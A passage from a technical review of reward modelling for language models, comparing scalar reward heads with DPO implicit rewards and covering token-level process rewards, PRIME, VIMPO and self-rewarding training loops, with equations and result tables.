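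| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Probability of Yes | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
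| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 56.3 | 51.7 |

The scalar head ranked responses more accurately than the implicit reward in all 18 comparisons on the held-out UltraFeedback pairs and in all 18 on the paraphrased ones. Both kinds of model had ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly, so a worse fit to the training data does not explain the implicit reward's lower accuracy.

The UltraFeedback results are weaker evidence about the effect of wording than they appear. Paraphrasing lowered the scalar head's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit reward's by 6.7. Translation into French lowered the scalar head's accuracy by 10.7 points and the implicit reward's by only 3.0. The implicit reward was less accurate on reworded responses mainly because it was already less accurate before the rewording. Razin and colleagues answer that held-out pairs are already a kind of token-level shift,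 because they resemble the training pairs in meaning but use other words. That is reasonable, but it means the paraphrases add little evidence about the effect of wording.

The results are stronger for models trained on RewardMATH. Both kinds ranked about 97% of held-out pairs correctly, but on mathematics from RewardBench, the scalar head was right 98.8% of the time and the implicit reward was close to chance. Razin and colleagues class this as a token-level shift because the subject stays the same. But the two datasets may differ in more than wording, so this test isolates the effect of wording less well than paraphrasing does.

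The gap on familiar data also seems to depend on the amount of training data. With UltraFeedback, the scalar head led on held-out pairs by 10.6 points here, after training on 2,000 pairs, but by only 1.7 points on average in Lin and colleagues' experiments, which used about 100,000. The base models and settings also differed, but the contrast fits the earlier finding that an explicit reward model learns more from small samples.

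### Other explanations

An implicit reward differs from a scalar head in ways other than its use of token vectors, so Razin and colleagues tested two of these other differences with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The implicit reward uses the network's summaries at every position, including those of unfinished sentences whose meaning may still change, while a scalar head reads only the last summary. To test whether this difference matters, researchers trained a scalar head on the average of the summaries at all positions, and it behaved much like the ordinary one. They acknowledge that intermediate summaries might still matter when the last word reverses a response's meaning.

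The other possible cause was the reference model. They trained an implicit reward on the policy's log-probability alone, and the results again hardly changed. This doesn't conflict with the drop that Lambert and colleagues saw, because their DPO models had learned to fit the ratio and were scored without the reference model only after training. Here the log-probability itself was fitted to the pairs.

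Changing the learning rate or beta didn't remove the pattern either. Results from models that score a response by the probability of "Yes" also support the token explanation. These models learn much as a scalar head does, and their accuracy in the experiments stayed close to the scalar head's, including on mathematics and code after UltraFeedback training, where both did worse than the implicit reward.

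### Where the implicit reward does better

That result is the main evidence in favour of implicit rewards, but the advantage varies between test sets. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward ranked 73.7% of the mathematics pairs from RewardBench correctly, compared with 51.3% for the scalar head, and 83.0% of the code pairs, compared with 75.4%. On RewardMATH, both scored 59%. The RewardBench mathematics pairs therefore account for three quarters of the average advantage. In those pairs, people wrote the correct solutions and a language model wrote the faulty ones, so a reward model can rank some pairs correctly by recognizing the style.

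The advantage on code is more convincing because it also appeared after training on RewardMATH, where accuracy was 74.0% compared with 60.4%. A correct program and a copy with a bug may differ by only a few tokens, so their summaries are probably almost the same. A score built from the probability of each token could be better at detecting the wrong token. Razin and colleagues don't determine the cause, and nobody has tested this explanation.

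Lin and colleagues had found no stable advantage. They tested Gemma-2B on the reasoning section of RewardBench, which consists of the same kinds of mathematics and code pairs. The percentages were:

| Training data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 70.3 | 65.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 83.0 | 71.7 |

The last row contradicts the results of Razin and colleagues, who also trained on UltraFeedback. Their implicit rewards averaged 78% on mathematics and code, and their scalar heads averaged 63%. Lin and colleagues' larger dataset is a likely reason for the discrepancy. If so, the implicit reward leads on these subjects only when the scalar head is trained on few pairs, but results from one small base model are not enough to establish this.

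All of these matched experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so how the two kinds compare at the size of today's leading models is unknown. Lin and colleagues found a gap on new datasets of 3.7 points for Gemma-2B, 1.4 for Gemma-7B and 3.2 for Mistral-7B, which shows no clear trend with size. RewardBench included a 70-billion-parameter DPO model but no matching scalar model. *RMGAP*, the closest thing to a later replication, also found the scalar head more accurate, but its models were small too.

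### What accuracy leaves out

Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores are a good predictor of how well a reward model picks the best of several finished responses. For reinforcement learning, they found that accuracy was necessary but not sufficient, and that the best reward model also depended on the policy. If the reward model and policy came from different model families, the trained policy could be much worse, even when the reward model scored near the top of the benchmark.

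Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between rewards. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely to the extent that it scores above the policy's average, so training is slow if a reward model gives all of a policy's responses nearly the same score, even if it ranks them perfectly. Razin and colleagues measured the average absolute gap between the scores of the two responses in a test pair, divided by the standard deviation of all scores so that the scale didn't matter. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the average gap was 1.01 for scalar heads and 0.81 for implicit rewards.

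The wider gap is a second advantage for the scalar head, but only when the better response gets the higher reward. On mathematics and code, scalar heads trained on UltraFeedback had wider gaps than implicit reward models (0.81 versus 0.73) but lower accuracy.

Accuracy also treats all errors alike. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors do no harm to reinforcement learning and that a few speed it up. In their simplest setting there is one prompt, the responses have no features in common, and there is no KL penalty. The policy's raw score for a response, its logit, then grows at the rate

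$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the policy's current responses. A response needs both a good reward and a reasonable probability to gain quickly.

Suppose a policy gives the best response a probability of 1%, a mediocre one 20%, and each of 79 bad ones 1%. The true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1:

| | Best | Mediocre | Each bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
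| Growth rate with the true rewards | 0.016 | 0.284 | −0.004 |
| Growth rate if the mediocre response scores −1 | 0.020 | −0.004 | −0.0002 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre response grows about 18 times as fast as the best one. It takes up so much probability that the best response becomes less likely at first. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the policy moves towards the best response from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough initially.

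A reward model can do harm by giving a bad response the top score, or by giving an above-average score to a bad response that is already common, because the policy may get stuck producing it. Other errors make little difference. A response whose wrong score is still below the policy's average rarely gains probability, and a wrong score for a very unlikely response has almost no effect.

The helpful errors only speed up training. The best policy under the penalized objective follows the scores it is given, so with enough training the policy would keep the mediocre response too rare. A wrong score has no such benefit when the reward model is used to grade responses.

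From this analysis Shang and colleagues derived a "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong order as an error if every worse response scores below the policy's average. To test it, they trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and treated the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy. But the rank correlation between accuracy and improvement was below 0.4 for every version of accuracy they tried, and sometimes negative. Results were similar when a GPT model judged the policies.

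With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation of 0.4 is hard to tell from zero, so the experiment can't show precisely how much accuracy matters. It does show that a lead of a few points is a poor basis for choosing a reward model to train against. The two kinds differed by only 3 points in Lin and colleagues, although the explicit reward model did produce the better policy in their follow-up training.

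## Whether the implicit reward can score parts of a response

A scalar head usually ranks finished responses more accurately, but the implicit reward also scores every token, with no extra training. Token scores would be useful in long solutions, where a single score at the end doesn't show which step went wrong. They always add up to the implicit reward of the whole response, but training usually controls only this sum, so the individual scores may mean little.

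### The value of an unfinished response

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the log-ratio is a sum:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

A scalar reward head produces one number, after the last token. One could also apply the head at earlier tokens, but ordinary training sets no target for those outputs, and they need not add up to the final score.

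Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what the token scores mean for a perfectly trained policy. Write $y_{\le t}$ for an opening, the first $t$ tokens of a response. Its value, as before, is $V(y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$, averaged over the reference model's continuations. A complete response has a value equal to its reward, and the value before the first token, $V_0$, is $\beta \log Z(x)$. To get the best policy's probability for an opening, add up its probabilities for all responses that begin that way. The result is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)\, e^{(V(y_{\le t}) - V_0)/\beta}$. Dividing by the same expression for one token fewer gives

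$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = V(y_{\le t}) - V(y_{<t}).$$

A token's score is the change in value it brings, which is different from whether the token is right. This explains the log-ratios in the earlier two-token example, where only a good second token earned the reward of 1. Token A scored 0.31 because it raised the value from 0.62 to 0.93, which left only 0.07 for the good token after it.

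### One total, many divisions

Judges compare whole responses, so their preferences cannot determine the reward for each token. For example, one scheme might give 1 for a good second token and 0 for a bad one. Another might give 5 for the first token, A, then −4 for a good second token and −5 for a bad one. Any given response gets the same total under both schemes. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such schemes always imply the same preferences and the same best policy. The log-ratio is the scheme in which each token's reward is the change in value it produces.

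That choice is unique only if training fixes the implicit reward of every response. With limited data, a second ambiguity arises. Suppose the reference model gives each first token and each second token a probability of 50%, and beta is 1. Judges have compared only "A, good" with "B, bad", and 73.1% preferred the former. Two policies fit this equally well. One produces A 73.1% of the time and leaves the second token alone. The other leaves the first token alone and makes the second one good 73.1% of the time:

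| Response | Token scores, policy that changes the first token | Token scores, policy that changes the second token |
|---|---|---|
| A, good | 0.38 + 0 | 0 + 0.38 |
| B, bad | −0.62 + 0 | 0 − 0.62 |
| B, good (never compared) | −0.62 + 0 | 0 + 0.38 |

The DPO loss is the same for both, but they credit different tokens and disagree about the response that nobody compared.

There is little evidence that DPO divides the reward sensibly among a response's tokens. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries and showed a few examples. In one, they changed a $38,000 job offer to $250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. The token scores flagged both errors and changed little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but they describe it as a qualitative observation.

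The theory also implies that searching for probable responses should work like searching with a separate value model. For the best policy, the log-probability of a response's opening is equivalent, up to a constant, to the reward collected so far plus the value of what remains. In a test of this, beam search, which keeps several of the most probable openings at each step, raised win rates by 10 to 15% with five beams. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell, as happens when a search exploits errors in a reward.

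### Step scores from final answers

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Labels for steps are expensive. One automatic method, Math-Shepherd, samples eight continuations from every step and labels the step by whether they reach the right answer. A ten-step solution then takes 80 extra samples. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoided this by training the implicit reward on whole solutions and reading the step scores off afterwards. They tried several losses, including DPO. The simplest needs no pairs, only a label $l$ that is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one:

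$$-\,l \log \sigma(r) - (1-l)\log\big(1 - \sigma(r)\big),$$

where $r$ is the implicit reward of the whole solution. This cross-entropy loss treats $\sigma(r)$ as the probability that the solution is correct. The score of a step is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, times beta.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of these scores equals the value of the solution so far, with the learned $r$ as the reward. The identity holds for any two language models with positive probabilities, trained or not, so it is not evidence that the scores track correctness. The value also depends heavily on beta. If half of the continuations have a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the plain average is 0.5, but at the experiments' beta of 0.05, the value is 0.97. If only 1% have a reward of 1, the value is still 0.77. A mistake that makes success unlikely, but not nearly impossible, therefore lowers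 the value only a little.

$\sigma(r)$ also cannot be a well-calibrated probability here, because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, the average implicit reward over its correct solutions is at most $\beta \log 2$, or 0.035, which $\sigma$ converts to a 50.9% chance of being correct. The scores of wrong solutions have no lower limit, so the implicit reward can still rank every correct solution above every wrong one.

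The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. They then had three models write 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem in a test set, and picked the solution whose worst step scored highest. The table gives the average share of correct picks:

| Method of choosing | Correct |
|---|---|
| No choice, one solution per problem | 39.1% |
| Log-probability under the untrained Llama model | 45.8% |
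| Math-Shepherd, trained on the same problems | 47.8% |
| Implicit reward, cross-entropy loss | 48.4% |
| Best publicly available reward models | 49.1% |
| Implicit reward, DPO loss | 50.4% |

Math-Shepherd took about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version of the implicit reward. But choosing among finished solutions tests the step scores only indirectly. A model could choose well because its total scores are right, even if it divides them arbitrarily among the steps.

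Training the network to grade also made its own answers less accurate. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of the test problems before training, 28.6% after training with the cross-entropy loss and 25.8% after DPO. Only a fourth loss, KTO, improved the answers, slightly, to 46.6%, but it produced the worst grader.

### PRIME

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used token scores to train a policy. The method, PRIME, starts from three copies of one fine-tuned model, which become the policy, the grader and a fixed reference model. In each round, the policy writes four solutions per problem and a program checks the final answers. PRIME keeps problems of medium difficulty, scores every token with the grader's log-ratio, and updates the grader with the cross-entropy loss. It updates the policy using both the token scores and the correctness of the final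 answer.

A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 28.8% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks before reinforcement learning. After 240 steps, it averaged 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% with rewards for correctness alone. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps, but each step took 28% longer, so it needed about half the time.

Updating the grader during training was essential. Cui and colleagues tried a grader trained beforehand on 500,000 additional solutions. When they kept it fixed, it started out accurate but got steadily worse as the policy changed. Graders that kept learning from the policy's latest solutions became more accurate. Starting with a plain copy of the policy worked better than starting with the grader trained beforehand, perhaps because the copy learned only from the policy's own solutions.

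It is less clear that better credit for individual tokens explains the gain. In one comparison, the researchers subtracted the grader's running total from the final reward as a baseline, and this did much worse than adding up the scores of the current and later tokens. That sum equals the whole solution's implicit reward minus the running total, so the two versions contain the same information about individual tokens and differ only by an amount that is constant across the solution. The implicit reward for the whole solution must therefore account for the difference in performance.

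*PRIME* also inherits a general weakness of step rewards. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a rival method, PURE, is based on the objection that adding up imperfect scores compounds their errors, and the policy can learn to produce steps that are mistakenly scored too high. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) objects that PRIME works only for tasks with right-or-wrong outcomes. Its own method, for agents that take several actions, removes this restriction by applying the Bradley-Terry model to pairs of whole attempts, but the preferences still constrain only each attempt's total reward.

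### Training every prefix

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, identify this gap as the main fault of implicit process rewards. Training constrains the total, but developers then use the parts. They keep the log-ratio and change what it has to predict. For each opening of $t$ tokens, called a prefix, they compute the average score per token,

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

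and train it to predict whether the solution will end in a correct answer. The loss at each prefix is $-\log \sigma(\bar v_t - m)$ if the solution succeeded and $-\log \sigma(-\bar v_t - m)$ if it failed, where the margin $m$ pushes the two groups apart.

Every prefix gets the label of its whole solution, so a correct step in a failed solution counts as a failure. This matters less if the policy often reaches similar prefixes, because some continuations then succeed and others fail, and the best-fitting score reflects the share that succeed. In the example with two policies, suppose "A, good" is correct and "B, bad" is wrong. The new loss rules out the policy that changes only the second token, because that policy gives A and B the same score. But the loss credits A even if only the second token mattered, which the grader could learn only from solutions such as "B, good".

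ProcessBench tests step scores directly by asking a model to find the first error in a solution. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. The averages over its four parts were:

| Grader | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, DPO | 27.8 | 42.4 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| Implicit reward, cross-entropy | 25.4 | 42.2 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
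| Implicit reward, every prefix | 39.1 | 45.6 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| Q-RM, an explicit token-level model | 38.2 | 45.3 | 27.3 | 37.7 |

Training on every prefix helped with all four models, though the gain shrank to about 3 points for the largest. When used to choose among finished solutions from Qwen3-8B, the three implicit rewards scored almost the same (46.7%, 46.7% and 46.8%). One would expect this if earlier methods learn good total rewards for whole responses but divide them badly among the parts.

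The format of the solutions may explain part of the gain. Gao and colleagues trained the graders on solutions with labelled stages such as "assess" and "verify", and ProcessBench solutions lack these labels. Implicit rewards are known to depend on surface tokens, so the older graders may have failed because of the unfamiliar format as well as the poorly determined division.

Better step scores led to better policies. Qwen3-8B averaged 33.5% on five mathematics benchmarks when trained with GRPO, a common method that gives every token in a solution the same credit. It averaged 34.4% with PRIME and 36.3% with GRPO using the new scores. A further version, which also updates probable tokens that the policy did not choose, reached 37.7%.

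Single tokens remain hard to score. The researchers compared the change in value for each of 2,500 possible next tokens with the outcome of one sampled continuation, and the correlation was only 0.02. One continuation is a very noisy measure, and a single token seldom determines whether a long solution succeeds. Still, the result gives no reason to trust the score of any particular token. The value of the prefix separated successes from failures somewhat better, with an area under the curve of 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5.

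### Training the policy's own value

PRIME needs a grader beside the policy. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, use the policy itself. They define value as the plain expected reward under the best policy, which adds a KL term to the earlier equation. With a reward $R$ only at the end, summing over the response gives

$$\sum_{t} \Big( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - \beta\, D_t \Big) = R - V_0,$$

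where $D_t$ is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that position. VIMPO estimates $V_0$ by the average reward of several responses to the prompt and trains the policy to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. It also uses each term of the sum as the credit for that token in an ordinary policy update.

On four mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 39.5% with VIMPO and 37.4% with GRPO. After 200 steps with a quarter of the correctness labels flipped, it averaged 35.9% with VIMPO and 32.2% with GRPO. Kang and colleagues ran each experiment once, on one model and only on mathematics, so a lead of 2 points could be partly luck.

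VIMPO's loss, like PRIME's, constrains only a total, so the objection that Gao and colleagues raise against PRIME can be raised against VIMPO too. The policy is also probably far from satisfying the equation. If half the responses are correct, $R - V_0$ is 0.5 for a correct one. With beta at 0.0005, as in the main runs, the log-ratios would have to exceed the KL terms by 1,000 in total, or by 1 per token in a response of 1,000 tokens. The loss may still push the policy in a useful direction, but if the equation is far from satisfied, the token scores are only loosely related to values.

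### A reward from ordinary next-token training

All these methods need preferences or correctness labels. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, claim that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward model. Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the behaviour of someone who is assumed to pursue it. Suppose the writers of the training text maximize their total reward plus $\alpha$ times the entropy of their choices. They then pick each token with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the reward for the token plus the value of what follows. Finding the $Q$ that makes the text most probable is the same problem as next-token training, and the network's logits are a solution. Subtracting the value of what follows gives a reward for each token, and the sum over a response is

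$$\alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x).$$

Since $V(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, the score ranks them by plain log-probability. That ranking is the same as the one given by the implicit reward with a reference model that assigns every string the same probability, and it has the faults described earlier, such as favouring short responses and stock phrases.

Part of the mathematics was already known. Rafailov and colleagues had pointed out that any language model's logits are optimal for some reward, though that reward may not be well-behaved, and Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) had extracted rewards in a similar way in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The new claim, that the reward is a good one, depends on the assumption about the writers. If that assumption were true, a response twice as common as another would be better by $\alpha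 \log 2$ regardless of content, so a popular misconception would rank above a rare correction.

Li and colleagues prove that the resulting preference probabilities are off by at most $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$, where $H$ is the length of the response and $\varepsilon$ is the model's largest error in any token's log-probability. With $\alpha = 1$, an error of 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, the bound is 5, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. The token scores are even less certain, because adding a constant to all the logits at one position moves reward from the previous token to the next without changing the model's probabilities or its training loss.

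The method did surprisingly well on RM-Bench. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 70.2% without further training, compared with 70.1% for Skywork-Reward and 64.6% for the same Qwen model answering Yes or No. It did best on chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%), but its scores on mathematics (56.7%) and code (53.2%) were not far above guessing. Qwen's developers had also trained this model on preferences, so the result doesn't show what next-token training alone provides.

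Other tests are less favourable. When Gao and colleagues used the method to choose among solutions from Qwen3-8B, it averaged 40.5%, compared with 46.7% for DPO's implicit reward. Log-probability does contain some information about correctness, since the untrained Llama model reached 45.8% in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, where a single solution was right only 39.1% of the time.

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own reward, and its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. They explain the gain with a theorem whose error bound grows linearly, not quadratically, with response length. A simpler explanation is that the training sharpens the model's existing preferences. If the objective kept the entropy bonus, the best policy would be the original model, so training would not change it. Without the bonus, the best policy always gives the most probable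 response. Adding a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ towards the original model $\hat\pi$ makes the best policy proportional to $\hat\pi^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$, so likely responses become even more likely.

Sharpening helps when the most probable answer is right more often than a random sample. When the most probable answer is wrong, sharpening makes the model more confident in it. According to Gao and colleagues, a 2026 study by He and colleagues found that training on a model's own confidence often brings early gains followed by a decline. Li and colleagues acknowledge the danger of reinforcing biases and suggest occasionally correcting the reward with human feedback or fixed rules. They also show that repeating the process with the new policy's own reward brings no further improvement.

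### A teacher's scores for a student

Li and colleagues propose, but do not test, using a large teacher model's token rewards to train a small student model by reinforcement learning. If the reward is the teacher's log-probability and the student gets an entropy bonus of equal weight, the best student is a copy of the teacher, by the same algebra as in Swamy and colleagues' first theorem. The student then learns to imitate the teacher, but trains on its own responses instead of the teacher's.

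A log-ratio transfers something narrower. Suppose the reward is beta times the log-ratio of the teacher $\pi_T$ to its own reference model $\pi_{T,\text{ref}}$, and the student pays a KL penalty of weight beta for leaving its starting point $\pi_{S,\text{ref}}$. The student's best policy is then proportional to

$$\pi_{S,\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{T,\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

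so it acquires what preference training changed in the teacher and keeps the rest of its own behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues discuss a related technique, proxy tuning, which multiplies a model's next-token probabilities by another model's ratio while it generates text, with no training at all. A student that learns from the sum over each whole response does not depend on how the teacher divides the credit. One that treats each token's score as complete feedback for that token would also learn from credit that the teacher has put in the wrong place.

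## What happens when one network both answers and grades during training

A student trained on a teacher's log-ratio acquires the teacher's preferences. If the teacher and the student are the same network, the student already has those preferences, and perfect training would change nothing. But developers have improved policies by training them on their own grades, so the improvement must come from something besides the score.

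### The best policy for its own implicit reward

Suppose DPO has produced a policy $\pi$, and a developer now puts that policy's implicit reward into the penalized objective. With the same beta and the same reference model, the partition function is

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 1.$$

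When the policy $\pi$ is also the reference, the probability ratio in its implicit reward is one. The logarithm of that ratio is zero, so the objective for any new policy $\pi'$ is $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)$. The maximum is zero, and only $\pi$ reaches it. This holds for every prompt, including unseen ones. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes this result before training policies on their own implicit rewards.

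If the developer keeps the reward but trains with a smaller weight $\beta'$, the best policy is

$$\pi'(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta/\beta'}.$$

An exponent above 1 exaggerates the changes that preference training made. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) tries out different values of beta without retraining by applying the same formula while the model generates text.

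Most methods that train in rounds use the latest policy as the next round's reference, which has the same effect as lowering beta. Each round adds the same log-ratio again, so the exponent on the first round's probability ratio is 2 after one extra round and 3 after two, as if beta had fallen to half and then a third of its original value.

In the earlier example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and DPO has learned rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with beta at 1. Suppose that training got B and C the wrong way round, and the true rewards are 0, 2 and 1:

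| | A | B | C | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| After DPO | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| One round on its own reward | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 | 1.13 |
| Two rounds on its own reward | 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.925 | 1.92 | 1.06 |

The learned reward rises every time, while the true reward peaks and then falls. More rounds cannot correct the mistake, because the order of the implicit rewards never changes.

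In practice, a program usually marks the higher-scoring response as chosen, however small the gap. These one-sided labels set no limit on the sharpening, so the developer has to stop training early.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which the reward is the policy's plain log-probability. With a KL weight of 1, the best policy in each round is found by squaring the previous policy's probabilities and rescaling them, so three rounds raise the original probabilities to the eighth power before rescaling. Three answers with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% would end up at 73%, 25% and 2%. Fu and colleagues prove that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But they count a policy as failing only when its most probable response has a probability of one half or less, so a policy that is confidently wrong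 counts as a success.

An outside judge makes a difference because it supplies the ranking that the policy learns. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) argues that each round of DPO with such a judge brings the policy closer to the one that the judge's preferences imply. By the algebra above, a policy with a constantly refreshed reference would eventually go past that policy and always give the judge's top-ranked response.

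### Changing the prompt between answering and grading

In theory, new prompts alone add nothing, since the policy is already optimal for its own reward on them. They can help if the policy answers one prompt and the answer is graded as a response to another. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this to extend English preference training to other languages. The policy, a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO on English pairs, answered requests in Spanish, Russian, German and French. To grade a Spanish answer, the method computed its implicit reward as a response to the English version of the request, with an added instruction to answer in Spanish.

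GPT-4o agreed with these grades on 65% of pairs on average across the four languages, compared with 56% for grades computed from the original requests. After two rounds, the win rate averaged across all training languages had risen by 12.7 points, or 6.0 after correcting for length. The network already encoded the relevant preferences, but its answers in the other languages did not yet fully reflect them.

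### Self-labelling with implicit rewards

The method in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, called DICE, starts from a policy that has been through DPO once. In each round:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. A program scores each response by beta times the log-ratio between the current policy and the previous one, minus a penalty proportional to the response's length.
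3. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair.
4. The program mixes these pairs with pairs from the original dataset, half and half in the best version.
5. DPO trains the policy on the mixture for 300 steps, with the current policy as the new reference.

Choosing the best and worst of 16 responses adds no information about what people prefer; it only determines where DPO applies the existing score. The length penalty and the original pairs do add outside information. Without the penalty, chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. With the penalty tuned to make the average lengths as close as possible, they were 21 characters shorter.

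Chen and colleagues tested the parts separately on Zephyr-7B-beta. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round:

| Training data | Length-adjusted | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 12.7% | 10.7% |
| Original pairs only | 13.4% | 11.1% |
| Own labels | 13.3% | 15.4% |
| Own labels and original pairs | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| Own labels with length penalty | 18.9% | 19.3% |
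| Own labels with length penalty, and original pairs | 19.0% | 17.7% |

Training on the policy's own labels raised the length-adjusted win rate by only 0.6 points, as expected if the loop mainly sharpens what the policy has already learned. Adding a length penalty raised it another 5.6 points. The penalty doesn't measure the content of a response, but it corrects a known error in the score, and sharpening works much better with the corrected score. Doubling the penalty undid most of the gain and cut the average response to 876 characters.

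A second round of the full method raised Zephyr's length-adjusted win rate to 20.7%. Llama-3-8B's rose from 18.2% to 25.1% and then to 27.6%. The improvement did not continue beyond three rounds.

The DICE paper also reports that the implicit reward labelled the policy's own responses better than a scalar head did, although scalar heads usually rank unseen responses more accurately. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for a scalar head trained from the same base model on the same data. But the pairs came from a dataset that DICE had built by pairing the responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards after the length penalty. A scalar head might have done better on pairs chosen at random.

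Lin and colleagues made the more direct comparison, by training policies with each kind of label. They trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback with DPO and trained a separate explicit reward model on the same data. Each then labelled the policy's responses to a new set of prompts for two rounds of DPO. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval:

| Source of labels | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
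|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Over two rounds, the implicit reward added 1.0 point, close to DICE's gain without the length penalty, and the explicit reward model added 3.8. Both were trained on the same preference pairs, so the explicit model's advantage must come from generalizing differently. This is a single experiment with a small policy, but the result fits both the algebra and the accuracy measurements. Gains leveled off in the second round with both rewards, so using a second network did not prevent this.

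### Self-labelling with stated verdicts

The fixed-point argument does not apply when the policy grades by stating a verdict, because the verdict is not a function of the response's probability. Zhou and colleagues found that the stated verdict and the probability-based grade disagreed about half the time. If a policy can recognize better responses than it usually writes, training on its verdicts can teach it to write them.

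In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on its own grades. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A version of the model wrote the judging examples, and the researchers kept only those that ranked responses as people had. In each round, a fixed model wrote new prompts, and the model being trained wrote four responses to each. It then graded every response three times, on a scale that adds a point for each of five qualities, such as relevance and clarity. For each prompt, the responses with the highest and lowest average grades became a training pair for DPO.

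| | After fine-tuning | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
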